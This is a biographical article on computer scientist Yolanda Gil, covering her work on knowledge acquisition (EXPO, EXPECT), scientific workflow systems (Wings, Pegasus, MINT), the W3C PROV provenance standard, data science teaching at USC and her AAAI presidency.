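# Yolanda Gil: career and work in artificial intelligence

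## Education and early research on knowledge acquisition, 1980 to 2001

Yolanda Gil is a Spanish-born American computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence, particularly software that takes in human knowledge and helps scientists do research. Since 1992 she has worked at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI), a University of Southern California (USC) research institute in Marina del Rey, where she also became a research professor. She has served as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an international scientific society, and joined the US National Science Board in 2024.

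Gil's early research concerns knowledge acquisition, the process of getting knowledge into a computer system in a form it can reason with. When she began, this was mostly done by hand. Knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, wrote down a rough version of what the expert knew, ran the program, and patched it each time it went wrong. Gil spent the years to 2001 trying to automate the patching. At Carnegie Mellon University she built a program that found gaps in its own knowledge by running experiments, and at ISI she worked on one that could identify what information it still needed from a person.

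### Madrid and Carnegie Mellon

Gil studied computer science at the Polytechnic University of Madrid from 1980 to 1985 and finished with an undergraduate thesis on simulating logic circuits. She entered Carnegie Mellon, in Pittsburgh, in 1986 and completed a master's degree in 1989 and a doctorate in 1992. Gil (2024) gives these dates in her *Curriculum Vitae*. Gruet writes in *Cloudwalkers cast highlight*, a short profile on ISI's website, that Gil came to the United States without knowing what a PhD involved.

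Jaime Carbonell advised Gil and chaired her thesis committee. The other members were Tom Mitchell, a leading researcher in machine learning; Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence and a Nobel laureate in economics; and, from outside the university, Nils Nilsson, co-author of the 1971 planning program STRIPS, which supplied one of her test problems. In the acknowledgements of her thesis, *Acquiring Domain Knowledge for Planning by Experimentation* (1992), Gil recalled that Mitchell kept pointing to the robot in his laboratory and made her think about how real the work could be.

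### What a planner has to know

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. It represents the situation as a list of facts and each action as a planning operator, a formal description of the conditions the action needs (its preconditions) and the changes it makes (its effects). In one of Gil's examples, a robot opens a door. The preconditions are that the object is a door, the robot is next to it, and the door is closed and unlocked. The effects are to delete the fact "the door is closed" and add "the door is open". If S is the set of current facts, an operator with preconditions P, deletions D and additions A applies when P is contained in S, and the new situation is (S \ D) ∪ A. Gil later used this kind of planning to assemble scientific data analyses.

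If whoever wrote the operator forgot the word "unlocked", the robot would open doors without trouble until it came to a locked one. In *Learning by Experimentation*, Gil (1994) noted that a missing precondition makes an action's result unreliable but does not necessarily make the action fail. When an effect is missing, the action remains reliable but the planner's list of facts becomes wrong. For example, after the robot puts down a box, the list still has the box in its hand. A missing effect can even help, as when an action has already achieved something that the planner was about to spend further steps on.

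Gil worked on this within PRODIGY, Carbonell's project to combine planning and learning in one system. Most of the learning in PRODIGY made the planner faster. Steven Minton and Oren Etzioni worked on rules to guide its search, Craig Knoblock on planning first in outline and then in detail, and Manuela Veloso on reusing old solutions. None of this changed the operators, the planner's descriptions of actions, so any errors in them remained. Robert Joseph wrote a module that took corrections from a user, and Gil wrote EXPO, the only module that acquired new knowledge about actions without a user's help. In 1990 she published a paper on the whole architecture with Carbonell, Joseph, Knoblock (who later became director of ISI), Minton and Veloso.

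The method behind EXPO predates Gil's thesis. Carbonell and Gil (1987) had described a version of it in *Learning by Experimentation* by October 1987, about a year after she arrived. That version became their 1990 book chapter.

### An experiment with a grinding machine

The thesis follows one case from start to finish. A planner for a machine shop has an operator for grinding a metal part. The operator requires a grinder with a grinding wheel and a part held in the machine with the correct side up, and it predicts that the part will have a new size and a smooth surface. The operator leaves out the requirement for cutting fluid, without which the grinder and the part overheat.

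EXPO checks the operator's preconditions against the state of the world, carries out the action, and then checks the effects. This time the size is right but the surface is still rough. EXPO assumes that the operator lacks a precondition, so it retrieves a case in which grinding succeeded and lists the facts that differ between the two situations. The missing condition should be in that list, along with many other facts. *Efficient Domain-Independent Experimentation* (Gil, 1993) reports that a typical list in the machine shop had between 50 and 100 candidates. A shortened list in the thesis has twelve, including that the part is brass, that the grinder has fluid, and that some other part in the shop is made of copper.

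There is an obvious way to search such a list. Arrange for half of the candidates to be true, try the action, keep whichever half contains the answer, and repeat. For n candidates this takes about log₂ n experiments, or six for a list of 64. But the planner would have to bring about 32 separate facts before the very first experiment, and the procedure breaks down if the operator lacks two conditions at once. Testing candidates singly needs only one extra fact each time, at the price of n/2 experiments on average. Gil therefore tested them singly and put her effort into the order, using three rules of thumb:

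- Generalisation of experience: a true precondition must have held every time the action worked. In the grinding example this rule leaves three candidates, namely that the part is brass, that its surface is saw-cut, and that the grinder has fluid.
- Locality: the facts that matter usually concern the objects the action touches. The copper part elsewhere in the shop drops out.
- Structural similarity: similar actions tend to have similar preconditions. Many operators that change the size of a part call for cutting fluid, only some mention the material, and none mentions the surface finish, so fluid goes to the top.

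EXPO then has to set up the experiment, which also requires planning. PRODIGY looks for a plan that fills the grinder with fluid while keeping every known precondition true. The user can choose policies for such plans, such as keeping them short or not undoing what the main plan has already achieved. Parts are protected most strongly, because a goal such as "drill this hole" implies that no practice holes should be drilled in the same piece of metal. Grinding works once the machine has fluid, so EXPO adds that condition to the operator and the original job resumes.

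EXPO searches differently for missing effects. When it finds that a fact has changed without explanation, it lists the actions carried out since it last checked that fact, then repeats them one by one while monitoring the fact.

EXPO does all this without any account of why fluid matters. Other researchers of the time gave their programs causal theories to explain failures, but Gil objected that somebody would then have to acquire and correct the theories as well. She compared EXPO to a person whose new pen will not write, and who tilts it, presses harder or tries other paper without thinking about ink flow or friction. Her argument is good for cases where trying things takes little effort. An explanation could still rule out candidates that EXPO has to test, and Gil acknowledged in her thesis that explanations are powerful.

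### How much it recovered

Gil tested EXPO in simulation. A complete set of operators represented the real world, and she gave PRODIGY a copy from which she had deleted preconditions or effects at random. She used two domains. In the first, which had 14 operators, a robot moved boxes between rooms and handled doors and keys. The second was the machine shop, which she modelled with the help of an expert machinist. It had 73 operators, 44 inference rules and 33 types of object, and its plans averaged a hundred steps. EXPO learned from one set of problems, and at intervals she switched learning off and counted how many plans for a separate set ran to completion. In the tests with missing effects, she counted wrongly predicted facts instead.

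| Domain and deletion | Items deleted | Items relearned | Test result before | Test result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 20% of preconditions | 12 | 10 | 2 of 12 plans ran | 12 of 12 |
| Robot, 50% of preconditions | 28 | 17 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Machine shop, 10% of preconditions | 16 | 9 or 10 | 5 or 6 of 20 | 15 to 20 of 20 |
| Machine shop, 30% of preconditions | 44 | 24 or 27 | 1 or 2 of 20 | 17 to 19 of 20 |
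| Robot, 20% of effects | 8 | 5 | 52 wrong facts | 10 |
| Robot, 50% of effects | 19 | 7 | 59 wrong facts | 20 |

The ranges for the machine shop come from two training sets and two test sets. Its 30% row is the most impressive in the table. EXPO recovered a little over half of the deleted preconditions, and nearly all the test plans ran. One would expect this of a program that learns only when a task goes wrong, since it picks up only the conditions that its tasks reveal.

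The same habit explains the row with the weak result. With half of the robot's preconditions missing, the 60 training problems never exposed one that the test problems needed, and eight of the 12 test plans still failed. Gil then let EXPO train on the test problems themselves. It found one more precondition, whose absence had caused all eight failures, and all 12 plans succeeded. Because EXPO had now trained on the test problems, this second result does not measure how well it handled new ones.

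Gil tested the planner on the large machining task with 10% and 30% of the preconditions missing, and ran the 50% trials only with the robot. Her abstract, however, suggests that the planner recovered from losing up to half its knowledge in the machining task.

The three rules of thumb greatly reduced the number of experiments EXPO needed. For the ten failures in the robot's 20% trial, Gil's figures add up to 17 experiments with all three rules and 332 with none. For the 17 failures in the 50% trial, the totals are 89 and 728. Similarity helped less in the 50% trial because similar operators were often missing the same condition, but it became more useful as EXPO learned. For example, once EXPO had learned that locking a door requires the key to be in the room, it ranked the same condition high for unlocking.

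EXPO required that facts take discrete values, that sensors be free of error, that the same action in the same situation always give the same result, and that nobody else change things in the meantime. Mitchell's robot would have met few of these requirements. EXPO could add missing information to an operator but could not remove a false statement from one. It also looked only for single observable facts, so it could not learn a condition of the form "either this or that". The thesis also describes methods for learning whole new operators, but Gil simulated those experiments by hand.

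### From the world to the expert

Experiments are also impossible or unacceptable in many fields where people want knowledgeable software. Gil gave the example of medical diagnosis, and suggested near the end of the thesis that a program in such a field might turn its experiments into questions for an expert. She described EXPO doing something similar by asking the user for help when it ran out of candidates.

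Gil joined ISI in 1992 as a senior research scientist, and her main subject became the questions programs ask experts to acquire their knowledge. She worked on this with William Swartout, who had long studied programs that could explain themselves. His earlier architecture, Explainable Expert Systems, stored a program's knowledge in a form from which it could generate explanations in English. *EXPECT in a Nutshell*, an overview of the pair's new system, describes EXPECT as a successor to that architecture that uses similar representations to guide people who are adding knowledge.

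EXPECT addressed a weakness in the knowledge-acquisition tools of the day. Many of them were built around one general strategy for solving problems. A common one was propose-and-revise, which drafts a solution, checks it against a list of constraints, and applies a stored fix wherever it violates one. A tool built on this strategy had fixed slots for constraints and fixes, and helped an expert fill them. This worked well unless the expert needed to enter knowledge for which the designers had provided no slot. Swartout and Gil (1995) argued in *EXPECT* that such tools let users change facts but gave them little help in changing the procedures that use those facts.

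Their remedy was to write the procedures out explicitly so that the system could analyse them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program estimates how long a ship will take to unload by dividing the weight of its cargo by the port's unloading rate. From that procedure, EXPECT can infer that every port needs an unloading rate. If a user adds a port with only its name and location, EXPECT prompts for the rate. If the user then changes the procedure to allow for the number of berths, EXPECT prompts for that number at every port in the system. No designer has to foresee the change, because EXPECT derives its questions from the program's current contents.

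Gil and Swartout called these links between facts and procedures interdependencies. In *Explicit Representations of Problem-Solving Strategies to Support Knowledge Acquisition*, Gil and Melz (1996) compared the approach with the fixed-slot tools, using propose-and-revise as the test case. EXPECT could help a user fill the usual slots, and also adapt the strategy itself, change the kind of information a slot holds, add new slots, and supply background knowledge that the program turned out to need. An earlier paper by Gil and Swartout (1994), also titled *EXPECT*, described how the system traces the consequences of a correction and works through any new errors with the user.

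Although their subjects differ, *EXPECT* and Gil's thesis system, EXPO, both use expectations derived from existing knowledge to find what is missing. EXPO detected a gap in its knowledge when events differed from its predictions. An ISI research report on *EXPECT* defines good knowledge acquisition as having good expectations about what to ask.

The US military sponsored much of this research. The Air Force had funded the thesis, and the 1994 paper came out of a planning initiative run by the Pentagon's research agency and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. Swartout and Gil used EXPECT to build a tool for evaluating transportation plans. In June 1996 Gil received an award from the same initiative for her part in a demonstration of automated air campaign planning, and that month she became leader of ISI's Interactive Knowledge Capture research group, according to her curriculum vitae.

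EXPECT was meant to let people who knew their subject but could not program maintain such systems themselves. In her group's preliminary trials on a travel-planning problem, people who were not programmers could write working procedures after a little training. Another preliminary evaluation found that users modified a system more efficiently with scripts, which are ready-made sequences of steps that guide a user through the further changes one change requires. These were early tests by the people who had built the tools, and they are better evidence that the guidance helped than that an expert could maintain a large system alone.

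EXPECT's design also meant that it depended on the expert being right, however much guidance it gave. It found gaps by comparing one part of a program with another. If a user entered an unloading rate ten times too high, or a procedure that ran perfectly but rested on a mistaken idea of how ports work, no information was missing and EXPECT would not ask a question. EXPO would have detected such errors, at least in a setting where it could unload the ship and observe the result.

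By 2001 the work had an audience beyond knowledge engineering. That January, Gil and her ISI colleagues Jim Blythe, Jihie Kim and Surya Ramachandran won the best paper award at the International Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces for *An Integrated Environment for Knowledge Acquisition*, an overview of EXPECT's tools. Later that year, Gil, Mark Musen and Jude Shavlik founded the International Conference on Knowledge Capture and chaired its first meeting.

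## Scientific workflows and provenance standards, 2001 to 2021

In the 1990s, Gil's EXPECT system prompted experts for knowledge that a program still lacked. From 2001 she applied the same idea to scientists' data analyses. Physicists and astronomers by then had analyses made up of thousands of separate computing jobs, which they could run on borrowed computers at many institutions. To do so, they had to know many mundane details, such as which machine held a file and which version of a program could read it. Scientists kept most of this information in their own scripts, in notebooks or in their heads. When the person who ran an analysis left, the laboratory could easily lose track of how it had produced a result.

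Researchers in several fields responded with the scientific workflow, a data analysis written as linked computing steps that software can run and repeat. Gil worked mainly on semantic workflows, in which the data and the steps have machine-readable descriptions, so software can check the analysis and fill in parts of it.

### Pegasus

Ewa Deelman, an ISI computer scientist who works on distributed computing, leads Pegasus, a system for running workflows on many machines. A scientist gives Pegasus an abstract workflow, which lists the programs to run and the files that pass between them, but not which computers to use. Pegasus locates copies of the programs and input files and assigns each step to a machine. It adds jobs that copy files to that machine and bring the results back. If an earlier run has already produced one of the intermediate files, Pegasus can drop the steps that produce it.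 It then hands the jobs to a scheduler, which starts each one after the jobs it depends on have finished.

Gil contributed AI planning and the descriptions of data and programs that a planner needs. In *The Role of Planning in Grid Computing* (2003), she, Jim Blythe, Deelman, Carl Kesselman and others treated each program as a planning operator. Its preconditions are that the input files exist on a suitable machine, and its effect is that an output file exists there. The scientist describes the data they want, and the planner chooses the programs to produce it and where to run them. The team tried this on a search for gravitational waves from pulsars. Unlike EXPO, this planner treated its operators as correct and did not repair them.

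### Wings

Wings, unlike Pegasus, is Gil's own system. It designs a workflow and then passes it to Pegasus or a similar system to run. Gil, Ratnakar and colleagues (2010) described it in *Wings*, an article in the first 2011 issue of the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems. Varun Ratnakar is a research engineer who also worked on most of the later projects in this section. Their coauthors included Deelman, Paul Groth, and Jihie Kim, who had worked on EXPECT's tools.

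A Wings user starts from a template, a workflow in which a step can be as general as "train a model". Every dataset in the system's library has a description, and every program has rules about what it accepts and produces. Wings works backwards through the template from the result, using each program's requirements to determine what the input data must be like. Once it has suitable data, it works forwards, predicting the properties of each intermediate file and using them to choose programs and set parameters. It discards any combination that breaks a rule.

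In an invented example, a template has one step that learns to predict rain from past weather records and another that applies the result to new records. The library holds three learning methods, each with one program per step, and four sets of past records, giving 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 possible designs. A rule that both steps must use the same method leaves 12. One method accepts only categories such as "hot" and "cold", and two of the record sets give temperatures in degrees, so Wings discards two more designs, leaving ten. When the scientist picks one, Wings can use the description of the records to find which column holds the rainfall and set that parameter itself. Wings does all this before any job runs, so bad designs don't waste time on a computer cluster.

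The system can also use this reasoning to adapt an analysis to its data. For *Mind Your Metadata* (2011), Gil, Pedro Szekely, Thomas Harmon and colleagues applied it to sensor readings from a California river. Hydrologists have several formulas for how fast a river takes up oxygen from the air, each valid for certain depths and speeds of flow. The system used the description of each day's readings to choose a formula for that day.

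According to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Wings* page, Wings also writes descriptions of the new data it produces, which makes results easier to find and reuse. But somebody has to write the original descriptions and rules, and correct them when programs change. That work is worthwhile when one set of rules serves many scientists, but it may well take more time than it saves for an analysis that a laboratory will run only once.

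### Provenance and the PROV standard

A workflow specifies the steps of an analysis, and provenance is the record of the sources, people and processes that produced a piece of data or a document. In 2008, Kim, Deelman, Gil and colleagues described how Wings and Pegasus could jointly record provenance. Wings logged the reasons for selecting each step and dataset, and Pegasus logged which machines did the work. Other systems kept their records in different formats, so a result that passed through several of them had no single machine-readable history.

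In September 2009, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, set up an incubator group to study this problem. The group was temporary and could recommend further work but not issue a standard. W3C's *Provenance Incubator Group Charter* names Gil as the group's initial chair. Members collected 33 cases in which people needed provenance and condensed them into three stories. In one, a news site wants to reuse a picture of a sweating panda and has to find out who took it, whether anyone has altered it and whether the licence is still valid.

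*Provenance XG Final Report* (Gil, Cheney and colleagues, 2010) defines the provenance of a resource as a record of the entities and processes involved in producing, delivering or otherwise influencing it. Under this definition, a file's creation date is provenance but its size is not, because size has no bearing on how the file came about. The report also separates provenance from trust, which is a judgement that people or programs make partly on the basis of provenance. It ends with 17 core concepts as a starting point for a standard and a draft charter for the working group that would write it. The concepts include resource, process execution, agent, derivation, version, and "recipe link", a pointer to the instructions that a process followed. The group deliberately kept the list short and left harder questions, such as how to archive old versions of web data, for later.

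The working group began in April 2011. Its chairs were Luc Moreau of the University of Southampton and Paul Groth, Gil's co-author on Wings, who was by then at VU University Amsterdam. The group released the standard, PROV, in April 2013 and closed that June. W3C's *Provenance Working Group* page lists 13 documents, four of them Recommendations, W3C's term for its standards.

PROV describes the past in terms of entities (things), activities (what people or programs did to them) and agents (whoever bears responsibility). In *PROV Model Primer*, Gil and Miles (2013) explain it through a blogger named Betty, who thinks she has spotted an error in a newspaper's crime chart. From the chart's provenance, she learns that one activity combined a government dataset with a list of regions, and that another drew the chart from the combined figures. Derek carried out both on behalf of a company called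 Chart Generators Inc. Betty now knows where the error could have entered and whom to ask about it. The newspaper, the company and the government agency each supply part of the record, so she can trace the chart's history only if they all use the same terms.

Gil led the group that did the preparatory work for the standard, and Moreau and Groth led the working group that wrote it. Some biographies credit her with leading the group behind the standard, but her own curriculum vitae distinguishes between the two groups. In the working group, she edited the primer with Simon Miles of King's College London, and ISI's record of the data model by Belhajjame, B'Far and colleagues (2013) lists her as one of 14 authors.

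The earlier group still influenced the result. According to the working group's page, its work was based on the incubator's review and roadmap. Some of the 17 concepts also appear in PROV under new names, with "process execution" changed to "activity" and "recipe" to "plan". Gil's group had drawn the concepts from ten existing vocabularies, mainly the Open Provenance Model, of which Moreau was the first author and Gil a co-author.

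### Wikidata and Siri

ISI has claimed that its early work shaped Apple's voice assistant, Siri, and Wikidata, the open database of facts that Wikipedia draws on.

Denny Vrandečić, who later founded Wikidata, spent part of 2010 in Gil's group as a postdoctoral researcher. With Gil, Ratnakar and Markus Krötzsch he built Shortipedia, which won third prize in that year's Semantic Web Challenge. Its contributors could gather statements about a subject from around the web, add their own, and attach a source to each. Wikidata, which opened in October 2012, also lets editors attach sources to individual statements. But Vrandečić and Krötzsch had been putting structured facts into wikis since 2005, when they started Semantic MediaWiki in Germany, and they had already proposed doing the same for Wikipedia. Shortipedia looks like a useful trial of an idea that Vrandečić brought with him.

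The case for Siri is weaker. It rests on CALO, a Pentagon-funded project of the 2000s to build an office assistant that would learn from its user. The research institute SRI International led CALO and gave ISI a subcontract, and Gil's group studied how an assistant could interpret the items on a person's to-do list. SRI spun off Siri as a company in 2007, and Apple bought it in 2010. The subcontract establishes that ISI was one of the more than 20 organisations in CALO, but it is not evidence that Siri's developers used anything made at ISI.

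### The tuberculosis drugome

The best evidence that scientists needed workflows and provenance comes from an attempt to repeat a study that Sarah Kinnings, Philip Bourne and colleagues at the University of California San Diego published in 2010. The study presented the tuberculosis "drugome", a map of which approved drugs might bind to which proteins of the tuberculosis bacterium. A drug that binds to one of these proteins might also treat the disease. The work took two years, and the researchers ran the computing steps separately by hand.

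In *Quantifying Reproducibility in Computational Biology* (2013), Garijo, Kinnings and colleagues rebuilt the analysis as a workflow in Wings. Daniel Garijo, then at the Polytechnic University of Madrid, was the first author and Gil the last. Kinnings and Bourne, both original authors, also took part in the reproduction.

The analysis has three main parts. One program compares a drug's binding site on its known target with sites on the tuberculosis proteins. Another removes pairs of proteins that are alike overall, since the interesting matches are similar sites on otherwise different proteins. A docking program then predicts how well the drug fits. The computer scientists on the team drafted the workflow from the article alone, refined it using the software's documentation, and then asked the original authors their remaining questions. At each stage they judged which steps a reader with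 the same information could have worked out.

The team concluded that someone with no background in bioinformatics could reproduce one of the 14 steps. A novice with basic training could reproduce seven: all six in the comparison of binding sites, one of the four in the comparison of whole proteins, and none in the docking. The article had left out some steps, such as sorting and filtering the results, which the team found only in the authors' scripts. Since publication, the public protein database had also replaced some of its entries, which caused a run to fail. The laboratory's licence for the docking program had expired, and the replacement program did not recognise some drug molecules until the team added a conversion step.

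Garijo and colleagues estimated the total effort at 280 hours for a novice, or seven working weeks. Of these, 160 hours were for learning the workflow and running the software, and the rest were for individual steps. The estimate assumes that the original authors answer questions. Based on the team's scoring, a novice without their help would get stuck halfway.

The new workflow found all the drugs in the original map and ranked them in almost the same order, but it found significantly more connections per drug. The team suspected that newer software and data caused the difference. The result supports the original ranking more than the details of the map, and shows why it matters to record software and data versions.

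Kenall, Edmunds and colleagues (2015) repeated the 280-hour figure in an editorial, *Better reporting for better research*, but presented the whole exercise as Bourne's and did not mention Garijo or Gil in their account of it. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from one article, and the team assigned the scores by judging what typical readers could do, without recruiting separate groups of novices and experts to try.

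The team published the finished workflow with its data, software and a provenance record in the new PROV format, so that others would not have to repeat the effort. Garijo and colleagues acknowledged that workflows decay as tools, licences and databases change. They also reported that newcomers in their laboratory used the workflow to learn the programs, then often ran them outside it.

### MINT

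Gil's largest workflow project, MINT (Model INTegration), extended the approach from single analyses to models from different sciences. It ran from 2017 to 2021 under World Modelers, a program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Dawson (2018) reported an award of $13 million, with Gil as principal investigator. According to DARPA's *World Modelers* page, the program aimed to link dozens of models and produce projections within weeks or even hours, soon enough to avert a crisis.

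A drought affects rivers, then crops, then prices and incomes. Climate scientists, hydrologists, agronomists and economists each model their own part of this chain, using different variables, map grids and time steps. *An AI Approach to Integrating Climate, Hydrology, and Agriculture Models* (Berhanu, Bisrat and colleagues, 2022) notes that connecting these models properly typically takes many months or even years. A senior official at Ethiopia's water and energy ministry told Gil that the reports on his desk each covered one narrow subject and that some of their recommendations contradicted each other, according to USC's *How Big Data Can Help Feed Us*.

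MINT builds on both Wings and Pegasus. It stores descriptions of each model's variables, requirements and limits. The analyst states a problem, and MINT uses these descriptions to help select models, find and convert data, and set up and run scenarios. MINT's user guide gives an example about food in South Sudan. One task estimates crop production with flooding during the growing season, and another estimates it without flooding. The difference is the expected loss. Because floods also matter at planting time, the simulation has to start earlier than the period the analyst asked about, which a hydrologist or agronomist would know but a ministry analyst might not.

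The work needed many specialists. *Artificial intelligence for modeling complex systems* (Gil, Garijo and colleagues, 2021), the project's main paper, has 35 authors. They include Garijo, who had by then moved to ISI, the climate scientist Deborah Khider, Ratnakar, Deelman, and Gil's old PRODIGY colleague Craig Knoblock.

By 2022 MINT held climate, water and crop models for parts of Ethiopia, Kenya and South Sudan, and Berhanu and colleagues were using it to study drought. The plan had included economic models from the start, and Garijo, Khider and colleagues listed socioeconomic models among MINT's contents in 2019. However, the 2022 description of the African models mentions none. *Towards Democratizing Modeling at Scale* (Gil, Osorio and colleagues, 2021) describes connecting MINT to a supercomputing centre in Texas so that non-modellers could run large sets of scenarios.

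These uses are good evidence that software can take over much of the labour of preparing and linking models. MINT checks that models fit together, but the accuracy of their forecasts depends on the models and on local data. In a follow-up, *A framework for the broad dissemination of hydrological models for non-expert users*, Schaffhauser, Garijo and colleagues (2023) had hydrologists package two established water models so that non-experts would see only the functions they needed. This makes the models much easier to run, but users who never see the other settings are less likely to notice when one is wrong for the river in question.

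## AAAI presidency, university teaching and fellowships, 2002 to 2024

While building workflow systems at ISI, Gil also took on more teaching at USC and more administrative work in her profession. In 2016 she began teaching data analysis to students who could not program, using Wings as the classroom software, and in 2020 she took charge of USC's data science programs. Over the same period she led the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and then the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

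### Posts at USC

According to her curriculum vitae, Gil became associate director for research of ISI's Intelligent Systems Division, which has more than a hundred researchers and students, in September 2002. USC promoted her from research associate professor to research professor of computer science in August 2009. She became ISI's director of knowledge technologies in 2010, and in 2016 she also became a research professor in USC's Spatial Sciences Institute, which works on geographic data. ISI named her a principal scientist in June 2018, when it first awarded that title.

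Research professors at American universities have faculty rank but work mainly on research. They are usually outside the tenure system and often have to raise much of their salary from grants. They may teach and supervise students but seldom have a full teaching load. Gil's record fits this pattern. Her curriculum vitae lists seven postdoctoral researchers and three doctoral students, only one of whom, Marcelo Tallis, took his degree at USC. His 1999 thesis was about using scripts to modify knowledge-based systems, the approach her group had tried in EXPECT.

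In June 2020 Gil became ISI's senior director for AI and data science strategy. *Yolanda Gil To Oversee Strategic Initiatives at Famed USC Information Sciences Institute* (Jones, 2020) described her duties as choosing problems for large projects, assembling teams from different fields and helping to write the funding proposals. A year later USC's Viterbi School of Engineering made her director of its new initiatives in AI and data science.

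Her titles in late 2026 are harder to establish, because USC's websites give different lists. The university launched a computing school in 2024 and celebrated its renaming as the Stevens School in October 2026, after a $200 million gift that Cohen (2026) reports in *Moving at the Speed of Light* came from Mark and Mary Stevens. The school's *Faculty Directory* lists Gil as a research professor of computer science and spatial sciences and a principal scientist at ISI. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Yolanda Gil* gives the latter title as "distinguished principal scientist" and adds that she is an ISI Fellow and directs the institute's major AI and data science initiatives.

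The biography on that page also lists her as director of the data science program, but this is outdated. USC's *Meet Our Leadership & Faculty*, last updated in March 2026, names Emilio Ferrara as interim director. The website of Gil's research group, Knowledge Capture and Discovery, omits that post and lists a newer one, director of ISI's Center on Artificial Intelligence for Health. Cohen's *$1M Investment and a New Director Fuel AI for Health Innovation* reports that USC had recently awarded the centre $1 million when she took over. It is therefore safe to credit her in late 2026 with the two professorships, the principal scientist rank and the senior post at ISI, but not with the data science directorship.

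### Data science without programming

Gil's first regular course at USC was on AI planning, which she taught to graduate students from 1996 to 2003. The computer science department required it for the PhD from 1998. Her next course was for students of subjects such as journalism and geography who had data to analyse but did not take programming classes. She outlined it in a 2014 workshop paper, *Teaching parallelism without programming*.

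Most data science courses of the time excluded these students or began by teaching them to program. In *Teaching Big Data Analytics Skills with Intelligent Workflow Systems*, Gil (2016) gave the example of an introductory Coursera course that required two college-level programming courses. She agreed that programming is always worth learning, but thought many students would never put in the time and could still learn how data analysis works.

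Her students used Wings, which had a library of ready-made programs for tasks such as cleaning up text, grouping similar documents and finding the outlines of objects in a photograph. A student dragged programs onto a canvas and connected the output of one to the input of the next, and Wings checked that the steps fitted together. The programs could be in Java, C++ or Python, but students did not need to read the code. Students could also write simple if-then rules. One student's rule set the number of bars in a chart according to the size of the dataset.

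Gil argued for teaching whole workflows partly because the early steps can strongly affect the result. For example, a program that sorts documents into categories must first turn each text into numbers. Gil reported that different ways of doing this can change the program's accuracy by 5 to 10 percent, while changing only the sorting method typically changes it by 0.5 to 5 percent. A course that covers only sorting methods therefore leaves out the larger effect. With a complete workflow, students can replace an early step and see how the result changes.

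The course also covered parallel computing, which beginners' courses often leave out. A workflow diagram makes the idea fairly easy to see. Many computers can each prepare a few documents at the same time, but the step that learns from the whole collection can't start until they have all finished, so adding computers speeds up only part of the job. Other lessons covered provenance, data licences and how to cite a dataset.

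Gil tried out the material in the summer of 2015 with three undergraduates from outside computer science and one high-school student. All four could follow it, and they built new workflows for statistics, images and social networks. This is weak evidence that people who cannot program could follow the course, because the students had learned basic programming in introductory courses, and one taught herself the language R. Gil had somewhat better evidence from an earlier project, in which high-school students who could not program used her group's workflows to analyse web documents. She taught the full course four times between spring 2016 and the end of 2018. USC made it compulsory in two new master's degrees, in communication informatics and spatial informatics.

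In 2021 she applied the argument to undergraduate teaching. *Interleaving Computational and Inferential Thinking*, by Adhikari and colleagues, had described the data science program at the University of California, Berkeley, whose introductory course teaches students to program in Python. In *More Computing and Less Programming*, Gil (2021) praised the program and its effect on the rest of the campus, then proposed changes that could open data science careers to more students. The distinction in her title goes back to the course at USC, where "programming" meant writing the code and "computing" meant ideas that do not depend on any one language, such as how to divide an analysis into steps and what each step requires of its data.

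Students who can only connect existing programs will get stuck when the library lacks one they need. USC's interdisciplinary master's programs seem designed to prevent this. According to USC Viterbi's *Data Science & Cyber Security*, they admit people with no programming background, but their introductory courses teach both programming and computational thinking before students move on to subjects such as machine learning.

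Gil helped run many of these degrees. Each combines data science from the engineering school with another subject, usually from another USC school. She became co-director of the master's degrees in communication and spatial data science in 2017, healthcare and public policy in 2018, and environmental data science in 2019. That year she also became co-director of a dual degree with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its graduates receive a master's degree from each university, according to USC's *Undergraduate Programs*. After three years as associate director, Gil became director of all the data science programs in July 2020.

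According to a biography that USC Information Sciences Institute had posted by May 2024, the programs had over 1,000 students enrolled, and Gil had created ten joint degrees. Her January 2024 curriculum vitae lists six that she co-directed, including the one with Tsinghua, so the ten presumably include others that she helped set up but did not run.

From September 2018 she also directed CKIDS, a USC centre for interdisciplinary data science. In its semester-long "DataFest" events, students work on real data projects with advice from faculty across the campus, according to USC (2024).

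### Offices at ACM and AAAI

Gil joined AAAI's governing council in 2003, when the society was losing ground to specialised conferences started by researchers on software agents, user interfaces and the semantic web. In 2005 she gave the council a long report that included statistics on ten of these conferences and described the opportunities AAAI had missed. By her own account, the report led to a major overhaul of AAAI's outreach and conference committees. She chaired the conference committee from 2006 to 2009 and started a symposium on teaching AI, which first met in 2010. Her 2016 paper on the course for non-programmers appeared in the symposium's proceedings.

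Gil chaired ACM's Special Interest Group on Artificial Intelligence for two terms, from 2010 to 2016. The group has more than a thousand members and sponsors conferences on subjects such as human-robot interaction. While she was chair, it launched a quarterly magazine, *AI Matters*, in 2014 and a conference for early-career researchers in January 2015.

AAAI's members then elected Gil as the society's 24th president. She was president-elect from 2016 to 2018, president from 2018 to 2020 and past president from 2020 to 2022. Some accounts give 2016–2018 as her presidency, but Subbarao Kambhampati was president then. The dates are easy to confuse because she was elected in 2016. That year, USC Information Sciences Institute's *Yolanda Gil Named ACM Fellow* mentioned that AAAI had already elected her its 24th president, but didn't give the start of her term.

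During Gil's time in office, AAAI established a $1 million prize for AI that benefits humanity, funded by Squirrel AI, a Chinese education company. She was the founding chair of the award committee, serving in 2020 and 2021. The first winner was Regina Barzilay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for using machine learning to find new antibiotics and detect breast cancer early. In February 2020, Gil gave her presidential address on whether AI will write scientific papers. As past president, she set up a committee to represent AAAI in US policy matters.

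### The 20-year research roadmap

The largest project of Gil's presidency was a plan for American AI research over the next two decades. It began with the Computing Community Consortium, a part of the Computing Research Association (CRA) that helps researchers set long-term goals and present them to government. The consortium asked AAAI's leaders to take charge, and Gil worked on the plan with Bart Selman of Cornell University, the president-elect, who succeeded her in 2020.

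Gil and Selman designed three two-day workshops, held between November 2018 and January 2019, and recruited two other researchers to lead each one. Participants discussed what society might want from AI, worked out what research this would take, and set 20-year goals with milestones at five, ten and 15 years. More than 500 people attended a public meeting about the results at AAAI's conference that January. Gil and Selman invited comments on a summary in March and on a full draft in May, and released the final version on August 6, 2019.

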